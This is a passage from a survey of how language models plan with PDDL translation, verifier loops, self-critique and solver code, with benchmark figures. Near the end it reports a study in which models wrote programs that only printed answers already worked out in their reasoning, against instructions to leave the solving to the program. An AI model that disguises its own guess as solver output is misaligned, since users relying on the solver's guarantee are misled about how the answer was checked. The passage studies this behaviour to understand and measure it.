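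Strong models sometimes gain nothing from translation. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used four PlanBench task sets to compare a system that writes and repairs PDDL with the same models planning directly. GPT-5-mini (2025) solved 76.6% of tasks directly and 91.6% through PDDL, while Gemini 3 Flash (2025) solved about 97% either way. The newer GPT-5.4 (2026) solved everything in three of the four sets through PDDL but did much worse alone. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to whether translation will help it.

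### Goals in people's own words

Sometimes the rules and the starting state are already available in PDDL, and only the goal needs translating. Even this can require reasoning. In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested versions of GPT-3.5 on goals for Blocksworld and household tasks. The model got nearly 99% of block goals right when the instructions described each stack block by block from the table up. When the instructions listed the blocks of each stack in a row, sometimes from top to bottom, accuracy fell to 52%, because the model tended to reverse the top-to-bottom lists.

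The household goals showed a similar split. The model had no trouble with "Set the table for two persons", although it had to supply the plates and cutlery from general knowledge. It got 74% right when the goal was to put an object in whichever box held three books, and 53% when it had to identify a sofa from a book inside a box inside another box. In both of these cases, the model had to work out facts about the starting state before it could write the goal. A planner can't help with this, because it starts only once the goal is written in PDDL.

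GPT-3.5 also tended to treat every request as valid. When asked to put two oranges on a table in a kitchen without oranges, it wrote two nonexistent oranges into the goal.

For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood collected 90 goals from employees of a company that uses planning to test video games, and half of the goals could not be expressed in the PDDL domain supplied. A classical planning goal is a condition on the final state. The domain can express that a particular bot is dead, but not that the player killed it with a shotgun, because no fact records the weapon. "Destroy the enemy's base within 30 minutes" needs a clock, and a goal that one rifleman should beat another half the time needs probabilities. A request for five tanks was too vague because it didn't specify which kind.

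For these 45 goals, the right answer was to explain that the goal could not be expressed. The six models, all from 2025, answered between 92% and 96% of the 90 goals correctly. Each wrote a PDDL goal for 2 to 4 of the inexpressible requests and wrongly refused 0 to 3 of the other 45. The best and worst models differ by only about four goals, so the ranking means little.

The prompt contributed to these good results. With an earlier version, the models often supplied a goal where none was possible, until Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. A prompt that only asks for a translation will probably produce more of these errors. They are worse than refusals because the planner will find a plan for the wrong goal without warning anyone.

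Balyo and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped when they pasted in a long problem file with many starting facts, so they kept only the list of objects. A system that also has to write the starting state can't leave those facts out.

### From long plans to long descriptions

A direct planner has to get every step right. A translator has to get every fact right, so the burden moves from the length of the plan to the length of the description. With independent errors, a plan of 100 steps at 99% accuracy per step is about as likely to be correct as a file of 1,000 facts at 99.9% per fact:

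0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To get a 1,000-fact file right 90% of the time, the model could afford only about one error in 9,500 facts.

Translation is most attractive when a short description leads to a long plan. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, but the usual PDDL version needs only about 90 starting facts. The description can also be much longer than the plan. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid may only have to move three squares, but recording which squares are adjacent, and in which direction, takes 360 facts.

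Real errors are often not independent, as when GPT-4 left Floortile's tiles disconnected. But a model can translate facts in separate pieces, because whether block b3 is on b4 at the start doesn't depend on how the model wrote the other facts. The steps of a plan are harder to separate, because whether a move is possible depends on all the moves before it.

In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared direct planning by a model with translation for a planner on 200 Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. They supplied the domain file, and the English description stated every starting fact separately. The models were Gemini 3 Flash (2025), DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024), which is not a reasoning model. By 30 blocks, each model solved 20% or less of the tasks when planning directly. When Gemini 3 Flash translated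 the tasks instead, it was right every time, up to 100 blocks.

The accuracy of Qwen's translations stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks, then fell to 30% at 100. Of the faulty outputs that Jiang and colleagues examined, 64% had extra starting facts and 57% had missing goals. When the researchers instead gave Qwen one sentence at a time, asked for one line of PDDL, and joined the lines, its accuracy at 100 blocks rose to 100%. Qwen could evidently translate each fact but made mistakes when it had to translate a long list at once.

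However, these translation scores measure only whether the file was right, not whether the planner solved the task. The planner often timed out or crashed on the larger tasks, so Jiang and colleagues counted a file as a success if it exactly matched a reference file. A working system would also need a planner that can handle such tasks. Even with half an hour for each task, LAMA solved only 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks in the competition-style test by Corrêa and colleagues.

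In that same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro directly solved 34 of the 45 tasks, which had up to 477 blocks. This doesn't contradict the failure at 30 blocks in the other experiment, because the conditions were very different. Jiang and colleagues used cheaper or older models and listed the facts by block number, so a model had to piece the towers together from scattered sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from PDDL files with solved examples and had a large reasoning budget. The steep fall by 30 blocks was specific to particular models and prompts, so it is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do on their own.

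Translation has its own weakness with short descriptions of large tasks. Most tests miss it because they give one English phrase for every PDDL fact, but people often don't describe large tasks that way. The sentence "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" corresponds to a problem file of tens of thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues call such tasks "unraveling problems" and wrote 270 of them in four domains. Direct planning failed on almost all of them. Ordinary translation often got much worse as the tasks grew, and even the best models sometimes lost more than half their accuracy.

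Childsnack, the sandwich-serving domain, was easier for the stronger models. With 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 80% of the files correctly and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 90%, but neither could complete the files with 1,000 children.

The remedy was to have the model write a short Python program that prints the problem file. The program can use a loop to place 5,000 blocks, so it stays about as short as the description. Jiang and colleagues call this a higher-order formalizer. With it, the two stronger models kept their accuracy as the tasks grew, and Qwen improved markedly. On large Childsnack and Elevators tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash also used between 1.5 and nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens with ordinary translation as with the higher-order formalizer.

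A model has fewer chances to make a mistake when it writes a program, but each mistake can do more damage. Qwen's errors in Childsnack were all in the loop that assigns children to tables. The loop divided the children into equal groups in order, although the description used a different rule, so it put many children at the wrong table. Asking the models to review the repeating parts of their code before finishing raised Qwen's accuracy in all four domains.

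### Which mistakes the planner can detect

A planner is sound only relative to the files it receives, so how a mistake comes to light depends on what it does to the file. The five-block task can illustrate each case:

| Problem with the file | Example | What the planner returns |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax or names | `(empty)` instead of `(arm-empty)` | An error message |
| No solution | b1 is not on the table | No plan |
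| Solvable, but the wrong task | The goal omits b4 on b1 | A valid ten-action plan that leaves b4 on the table |

The planner's parser reliably detects syntax and vocabulary errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists typical mistakes that planner-based checks expose, such as undeclared objects, inconsistent use of predicates (the kinds of statement that a domain allows) and missing starting facts. But these checks expose a missing fact only if its absence blocks every plan. If a file omits that a door is locked, the planner may return a plan that sends the robot through it.

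When the planner returns no plan, the cause is less clear. The file may be wrong, the user's task may be impossible, or the planner may have run out of time. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, say they could not distinguish an impossible task from one that needed a longer search. In their system, HALO, a small trained model chooses among 21 repair routines until the verifier accepts a plan. Some routines add starting facts, and one removes some to make the search smaller. These changes can fix a faulty file, but they can also turn an impossible task into a different, possible one.

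HALO succeeded on 94.9% of PlanBench tasks, but Mangannavar and colleagues counted any plan that was valid for the files HALO had written, so a plan would count even if those files misstated the task. PDDLCoder's 89.6% comes from a stricter test, in which a separate simulator with the correct rules ran each plan.

Models often write files that a planner can solve but that describe the wrong task. Across the six models that Laule and colleagues tested, 28 of 636 runs ended with valid files but no plan, while 136 produced a plan that failed in the simulator. A few of those failures came from a later step that converted plans into the simulator's format and got about 2% of correct plans wrong. Even so, the planner found a plan for most of the faulty files that passed the syntax check.

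Running VAL on the plan doesn't solve this problem, because VAL uses the same files. A person or program has to compare the files, or the plan, with the original request. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) added a language model as a critic to do this. The system accepts a problem file only if it passes the parser and a check against the domain file, a planner finds a plan, VAL confirms the plan, and the critic finds no mismatch with the English request. GPT-4.1 mini (2025) wrote the files and served as the critic.

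Even with all these checks, the system often accepted files that did not match the benchmark's reference file. Rosa and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, especially on tasks with time or numbers. But a mismatch isn't always an error. In the three-block reversal, a goal that also requires C to be on the table differs from the reference but describes the same task. For a few domains, Rosa and colleagues could use a test that accepts differently written files if they describe the same task. However, this test needs a correct file for comparison, which a real user wouldn't have.

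A critic that reviews plans can still prevent many failures. In PDDLCoder, this review cut the number of plans that failed in the simulator from 28 to 9. Gemma 4 had the same review step but still produced 31 such plans, because it often failed to detect their errors.

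## What does checking by an outside verifier add?

A verifier separates a model's valid plans from its invalid ones but doesn't change them, so it can't raise the number of tasks solved at the first attempt. In the competition-style test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of 360 tasks, and the plan validator VAL identified which ones. The success rate rises only when a system discards each invalid plan and asks the model for another.

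### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues named this design LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. The model receives the task and writes a candidate plan.
2. Converters, which can themselves be language models, put the plan into the format that each checking program needs.
3. A bank of critics tests the plan. Hard critics check correctness. VAL can check a PDDL plan, for example, and another program can check a budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models.
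4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into one message and adds it to the prompt, and the model tries again until a plan passes or the rounds run out.

For GPT-4's five-block plan, the next prompt would include the failed plan and VAL's error message that b5 is not clear. Feedback can be just "try again", or it can include the first error, all the errors or a suggested repair.

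The hard critics make the system sound, meaning that any plan it returns is valid, even if the model is poor. But its completeness, meaning whether it finds a valid plan when one exists, depends on the model. Unlike a complete planner, the system also can't establish that a task is impossible, because fifty rejected plans could mean either that the task is impossible or that it is hard.

People help write the rules once for each domain and fill in missing details once for each task, but they stay out of the loop. This saves labour, and it also addresses Kambhampati and colleagues' worry about the Clever Hans effect, in which someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' reactions.

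Kambhampati and colleagues intend LLM-Modulo mainly for tasks whose requirements don't fit into one formal language. A travel plan, for example, may need one critic to check the budget and another to check the variety of attractions. Adding a critic is easier than extending a planner. In robotics, *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) uses the same loop with a robot planning system as the verifier.

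With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 (2023) solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. It solved only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld, because it rarely proposed a valid plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues also tried a travel benchmark where the best earlier prompting methods had succeeded 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ten rounds with critics raised the success rate about sixfold, but most requests remained unsolved. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with stronger models and added three kinds of scheduling task. The table gives the success rates without critics and after up to ten rounds with them.

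| Tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries (180) | 3% → 15% | 8% → 24% | 4% → 25% |
| Trips through several cities (1,600) | 6% → 12% | 3% → 40% | 39% → 47% |
| Meetings with friends (1,000) | 33% → 52% | 49% → 60% | 57% → 70% |
| Calendar appointments (1,000) | 37% → 62% | 56% → 83% | 73% → 89% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so the models could get feedback based on the scoring criteria up to ten times. A real traveller would need another source of critics. Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could write critics that worked as well as the originals after minor corrections, such as fixing syntax.

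The guarantee also covers only what the critics check. In the meeting tasks, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic that Gundawar and colleagues describe checks only whether the planned meetings can take place. So a plan to meet one friend could pass even if it was possible to meet five.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try produces a valid plan with probability p, the tries are independent, and the verifier is sound. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

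1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance of success is 0.92. A model that fails on 19 of 20 tries can therefore be part of a system that fails on about one task in 13. If p = 0, the chance of success is zero for any number of tries.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average p for a whole set of tasks can mislead badly. If p is 0.1 for half the tasks and zero for the other half, the average is 0.05, but fifty tries will solve only about half the tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a real case in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) solved 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten tries should be right for 96% of them. The true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

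When tasks differ in difficulty, the result is always lower than the formula gives for the average p, so the formula sets an upper limit on what plain repetition can achieve across a set of tasks. If a system does clearly better than that limit, its later tries must have been better than its first.

This helps in interpreting an experiment from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), which ran o1-preview with sound verifiers on the paper's hardest tasks. The Blocksworld tasks had 6 to 20 blocks, and their shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps. In graph colouring, the model must colour every point of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate without a verifier, counting each round as one try.

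| Tasks | Alone | Cost | With verifier | Rounds | Cost | Limit for plain repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld (110) | 24% | $52 | 98% | 7 | $139 | 85% |
| Sokoban (55) | 13% | $43 | 44% | 7 | $203 | 61% |
| Graph colouring (50) | 64% | $27 | 94% | 10 | $56 | over 99% |
| Travel itineraries (180) | 10% | $68 | 65% | 10 | $432 | 65% |
| Ten-city trips (200) | 4% | $131 | 16% | 4 | $535 | 15% |

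In Blocksworld, o1-preview did better than repetition can explain, so it probably used the feedback. The smaller o1-mini did the same with the itineraries, rising from 1.7% to 41% in ten rounds, when repetition alone could have reached at most about 15%. In Sokoban, o1-preview fell well short of the limit for repetition, which suggests that some of the puzzles were beyond it.

The total cost rose by a factor of two to six, but the cost per solved task changed much less. In Blocksworld, the cost per solved task fell from about $2.00 to $1.29, because most of the money spent on o1-preview alone went to failed attempts. In Sokoban, it rose from about $6 to $8.50.

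Valmeekam and colleagues also found that a cheap model in a loop with a verifier could beat an expensive model alone. GPT-4o-mini, with up to 50 rounds, solved 97% of the calendar tasks for $2.48, while o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70 without a verifier. Where a classical planner could be used, it was far cheaper than either approach. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 of the smaller Blocksworld tasks on a personal computer in an average of 0.12 seconds each.

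### Does the criticism help, or only the extra tries?

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They tested GPT-4 on 100 tasks of each of four kinds, with a sound verifier checking its answers. In some runs, GPT-4 received the same prompt every time until the verifier accepted an answer or the tries ran out. In others, the prompt included all its earlier attempts and some feedback on each, for up to 15 rounds. One of the four kinds of task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

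| Percentage solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Same prompt, 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Same prompt, 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Told only that the answer was wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Told the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Told every error | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Their results support this for graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, where detailed feedback did no better than repeating the original prompt. Repeating it also used fewer tokens, because the prompt didn't grow with every failure.

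Ordinary Blocksworld is an exception that they play down in their summary. GPT-4 solved 87% of the 100 tasks when told the first error, compared with 68% for the same number of plain repeats, a gap too large to be chance. An objection such as "b5 is not clear" points directly to the repair, moving whatever is on b5. In graph colouring, recolouring a point to fix one conflict can easily create another, which may be why knowing the conflict helped so little.

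Gundawar and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4o-mini on scheduling calendar appointments. Rejecting an answer without saying why consistently worked worse than naming the clashes, and naming only the first clash worked about as well as naming all of them. They ran the model at temperature 0, which makes it give nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt unchanged would have achieved little.

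Changing how the model searched made a bigger difference than changing the feedback's wording. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for several appointments per round instead of one, its success rate after ten rounds rose from 62% to 87%. For the travel itineraries, they removed from later prompts any accommodation a critic had already ruled out, and GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 36%.

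Later results are mixed. *ReFlect* (2026) found that two 70-billion-parameter models repaired only 5 to 16% of their failed answers, whether the feedback was a written critique, a list of broken rules or the output of a program. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate on the 8-puzzle rose from 30% to 68% with detailed feedback and up to three more attempts, but the extra attempts alone might explain the gain, since four independent tries at 30% could have reached as much as 76%.

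### When a model checks its own answers

Checking a plan is easier than finding one, so Stechly and colleagues tested whether a model could criticise itself instead of relying on an outside verifier. When GPT-4 judged its own answers in the same loop, its success rate in graph colouring fell from 16% to 2%.

In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques often mentioned connections that did not exist in the network. When it checked its own answers over several rounds, it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a worse one. In disguised Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans, and its success rate fell from 4% to zero with self-checking. Self-checking improved results only in ordinary Blocksworld, where the success rate rose from 40% to 55%, compared with 87% when GPT-4 used a sound verifier.

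*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Blocksworld tasks with up to five blocks, self-criticism raised its success rate from 49.8% to 89.3%, nearly as high as the 91.5% it reached with VAL. For each judgement, the model checked the plan five times and took a majority vote.

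The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. It told the model to go through the plan action by action, look up each action's preconditions, check them, and write down the resulting state, as VAL does. On tasks with up to seven blocks, one round of checking per plan with this prompt raised success from 56% without criticism to 80%. Success was 64% when the prompt left out the rules and the three-part procedure, and 57.5% when it only asked the model to verify the plan with step-by-step reasoning. Some of GPT-4's earlier failure may therefore have come from its prompts, although a weaker open model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve in Blocksworld even with the better method.

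Unlike GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro very rarely rejected a good plan. Most of its remaining failures were bad plans it had accepted.

The reasoning models that followed are much better at graph colouring itself. o1-mini solved 96% of Stechly and colleagues' problems. But *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models still sometimes included connections that weren't in the network. The most common error was answering that no colouring existed when one did, which these false connections could cause.

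Reasoning models seem to benefit little from a separate round of self-criticism. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine kinds of task, including Sudoku and mathematics but not planning. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a model accepted. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, this gain was almost zero when they judged their own answers and larger when they judged answers from other model families.

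Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already done most of the checking they can do. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model that misses an error during this checking is likely to miss it again in another round. Stronger models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

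The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) reviewed its own plans usefully inside PDDLCoder, but Gemma 4 31B missed many errors. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own answers much more accurately after training on that task.

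Researchers have also begun to use VAL during training. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trains models on VAL's feedback about their reasoning, and *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) rewards a model when VAL accepts its plan. This training aims to raise p so that a loop needs fewer rounds. It doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is valid, so the system still has to check each plan when it runs.

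### Verifiers that make mistakes

Many verifiers are not sound. Suppose one accepts every good plan but also 2% of bad ones, and the model again succeeds with p = 0.05. On each try, the chance of an accepted good plan is 0.05 and the chance of an accepted bad plan is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The share of accepted plans that are good is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019) ≈ 0.72

More tries make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change this share. Iyengar gives a general formula. If the verifier accepts good plans with probability τ and bad ones with probability f, the chance of ending with a good plan after k tries is

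(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

Here a is the chance that a try produces an accepted good plan, and s is the chance that it produces any accepted plan. For the example, the results are:

| Tries | Good plan, sound verifier | Good plan, 2% error | Bad plan, 2% error | No plan, 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 27% | 3% |
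| 100 | 99% | 72% | 28% | under 1% |

The faulty verifier is almost as good as the sound one for a few tries, but does worse as the number of tries grows. The problem is greater on harder tasks. With p = 0.01, only about a third of the plans it accepts are good. If the task is impossible, every plan it accepts is bad, and there is a 64% chance that it accepts one within fifty tries.

Accepted answers are more accurate than the model's answers overall only if the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers (τ) than of incorrect ones (f). When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it accepted 4% of the correct ones and 6.5% of the incorrect ones, so an answer it approved was less likely to be right than one it had not checked.

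In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of imperfect verifiers using small programming problems. Models wrote many solutions, which a standard set of tests accepted or rejected. A larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted solutions were correct. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned fractions into whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

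Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single try, so no number of tries could bring those models up to that rate.

Stroebl and colleagues then weighed the harm of accepting a wrong program against the benefit of accepting a right one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. Easy problems get a correct solution within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If the harm is large enough compared with the benefit, it is best not to try at all.

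Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the tests. The standard tests accepted 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o, compared with 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a small early model from 2023. This is compatible with the finding about weaker models, because strong models write few wrong programs. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, about 97% of its accepted programs are correct. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 88% of its accepted programs are correct.

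Using more judges does not reliably help. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to mathematics problems. One randomly chosen judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers, and a majority vote over nine such calls accepted 53%. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges shared fewer errors, nine calls raised the system's success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

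If the model can try again, rejecting a correct answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because it mostly just adds time. If the model has only one attempt, wrong rejections can outweigh the benefit of checking. In Iyengar's data on a software-repair agent, filtering through a language-model judge lowered the share of problems solved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge discarded correct repairs.

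For PDDL plans, VAL's error rate is close to zero as long as the domain file is correct. If the file omits a rule that the model often breaks, the loop will soon accept a bad plan, and running VAL again will give the same result.

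## What changes when the model writes code?

A model that plans directly must carry out every step of its method in text. If it writes a program instead, a computer carries out the steps without losing count. People can also inspect the program and run it again, and *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes these advantages among its reasons for building systems around code. How much of the planning the model still does depends on the kind of program it writes.

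### Three kinds of program

Suppose someone wants the earliest one-hour meeting between 9:00 and 17:00, but is busy from 9:00 to 10:00. The example comes from *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025). A model can state the conditions in code and leave the search to the constraint solver Z3:

```
start = Int('start')
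opt = Optimize()
opt.add(start >= 9, start + 1 <= 17)
opt.add(Or(start + 1 <= 9, start >= 10))
opt.minimize(start)
opt.check()
print(opt.model()[start])
```

The two `opt.add` lines state the working hours and the clash. Nothing in the program specifies how to look for the answer. Alternatively, the model can write the search itself in ordinary Python:

```
for start in range(9, 17):
    if start + 1 <= 9 or start >= 10:
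        print(start)
        break
```

This program tries each hour in turn and stops at the first one that works, printing 10 as the other program does. The model had to choose a search method as well as state the conditions, and it could have got either wrong.

Each of these programs solves a single task. A general program solves every task of the same kind, whatever its size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. This program solves it:

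```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

To move n discs, a recursive Tower of Hanoi program moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the others back on top of it. The program does not search, because its author already knew a method that works for any number of discs.

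Writing constraints for Z3 is a form of translate-then-solve, like writing PDDL or a program that prints PDDL. When a model writes its own search or a general program, it also supplies the method for finding a plan, which the planner would otherwise provide.

### Planning a trip with a solver

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, used Z3 on the travel benchmark where o1-preview reached 65% with ten rounds of outside criticism. A request names the cities, the number of days, the budget and sometimes conditions on transport or lodging. The model first breaks it down into steps in English, then turns each step into code. For a three-day trip, for example, the step "the first journey is on day 0 and the last on day 2" becomes:

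```
s.add(And(t_dates[0] == 0, t_dates[1] == 2))
```

These are the shares of requests for which each method found a plan that met every condition:

| Method | Validation set (180) | Test set (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), planning directly | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| o1-preview (2024), planning directly | 10.0% | not tested |
| Mistral-Large (2024) with Z3 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 93.3% | 90.2% |
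| Claude 3 Opus (2024) with Z3 | 93.3% | 93.9% |

The direct planners had all the flight and hotel information they needed, so their failures came from combining it. Mistral-Large's failures with Z3 were mostly safer, because it often produced no plan instead of a wrong one, and 97% of the plans it delivered on the test set were correct. The solver rarely held the system back, reaching its 30-minute limit on 1.3% of the requests.

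A solver can also show that a request is impossible, which a loop of proposals and rejections cannot do. When a request is impossible, Z3 returns a set of conflicting conditions. Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible requests for international trips and had GPT-4 use these conflicts to suggest changes, such as a larger budget. They simulated travellers who refused to give up certain wishes. Within ten rounds, the system found a workable trip in 79% of cases, compared with 25% without the solver. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because without the solver GPT-4 had to make all its suggestions at once.

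The high success rates depended on human help. Hao and colleagues wrote sample steps and code by hand for nearly every type of condition in the benchmark, so the model mostly had to adapt existing code to new cities and dates. But it could go somewhat beyond these samples. The researchers gave GPT-4o (2024) one travel example and a few lines about each of four unrelated problems, such as finding the shortest route through several places. It found the best possible answer in 72% to 100% of cases, with 25 cases per problem.

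### Without worked examples

Amonkar and colleagues removed this help by giving the models prompts that showed the format of the answer but no sample code. They tested six models on 100 problems of each of four kinds: finding a time for a meeting, planning a trip using only direct flights, meeting friends around a city, and logic puzzles. Four of the models were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 (both 2025). Each model tried the problems in three ways: directly, by writing Python, and by writing code for Z3. If a program crashed or found no answer, the model could revise it up to five times.

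Models did worse writing code than solving problems directly in most of the 24 pairs of model and problem type. The paper's abstract gives the number as 15, but its detailed results add up to 16, with 12 of the 16 pairs for reasoning models and 4 of the 8 for the others. Python beat Z3 in 15 pairs, so the abstract may give that count by mistake.

Python's lead over Z3 is surprising, since Z3 is built for this kind of problem and the model doesn't have to design a search when using it. Amonkar and colleagues point out that training data contains far more ordinary Python than Z3 code. Many of the crashes came from misusing Z3's commands.

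Most crashes disappeared after revision. The remaining errors were in programs that ran but returned a wrong answer, usually because the model had misstated a condition. One program used 9:00 to 16:00 for a period that should have ended at 18:00. The solver can't detect such a mistake, for the same reason that a planner can't detect a missing fact in a PDDL file.

Writing code also did not prevent the models from doing worse on larger problems. Amonkar and colleagues compared the fifth of problems with the most constraints to the fifth with the fewest. In 10 of 12 pairs, the Python programs' success rate on the harder group was less than half that on the easier one. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash translated 100-block tasks perfectly, but those descriptions gave each fact its own sentence, and a planner's language already existed for the tasks. A model that writes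 Python to plan a trip has to decide how to represent days and flights and then write a correct search.

The gains Hao and colleagues report are compatible with the losses Amonkar and colleagues report. Hao and colleagues' travel system had hand-written code to imitate, and it was compared with models that solved at most 10% of requests. Amonkar and colleagues compared models that wrote code without such help with reasoning models that already solved many of the problems directly. Translating a problem into code helps less when the model can already solve the problem directly, and more when someone has already worked out how to write the constraints.

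### Programs that contain the answer

Some of the programs did not search. In one trip-planning problem, DeepSeek-R1 worked out an itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that printed it. For the meeting at the start of this section, the equivalent program would be `print(10)`, which gives the right output without a solver having checked it.

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They collected 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B at scheduling, logic and Blocksworld problems. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program. Another language model then marked each paragraph of reasoning in which a model tried out or ruled out answers. In a sample of 110 paragraphs, its labels matched a human's on 103.

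The models did at least some of the solver's work in 85% of the attempts, and in 77% they reached a complete answer before writing the program. This work took up 24% of all their reasoning tokens. Most of it was wasted, because the programs usually computed the answer from scratch.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163, or 9%, took something from the answer in the reasoning:

| What the program did | Programs | Correct when the answer in the reasoning was wrong |
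|---|---|---|
| Printed the answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixed part of the answer and searched for the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searched in an order that led to the answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |

Of 84 programs that searched independently, 32% were correct even though the answer in the reasoning was wrong. Such programs can therefore correct some of the model's errors, while programs that just print the answer from the reasoning never do.

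The damage in this test was small. Only 31 programs, less than 2% of those that ran, are known to have copied a mistake and failed. Most of the printed answers came from GPT-OSS on one type of problem. But checking outputs can't identify these programs when the answer happens to be right, so someone who relies on the solver's guarantee would have to read the code.

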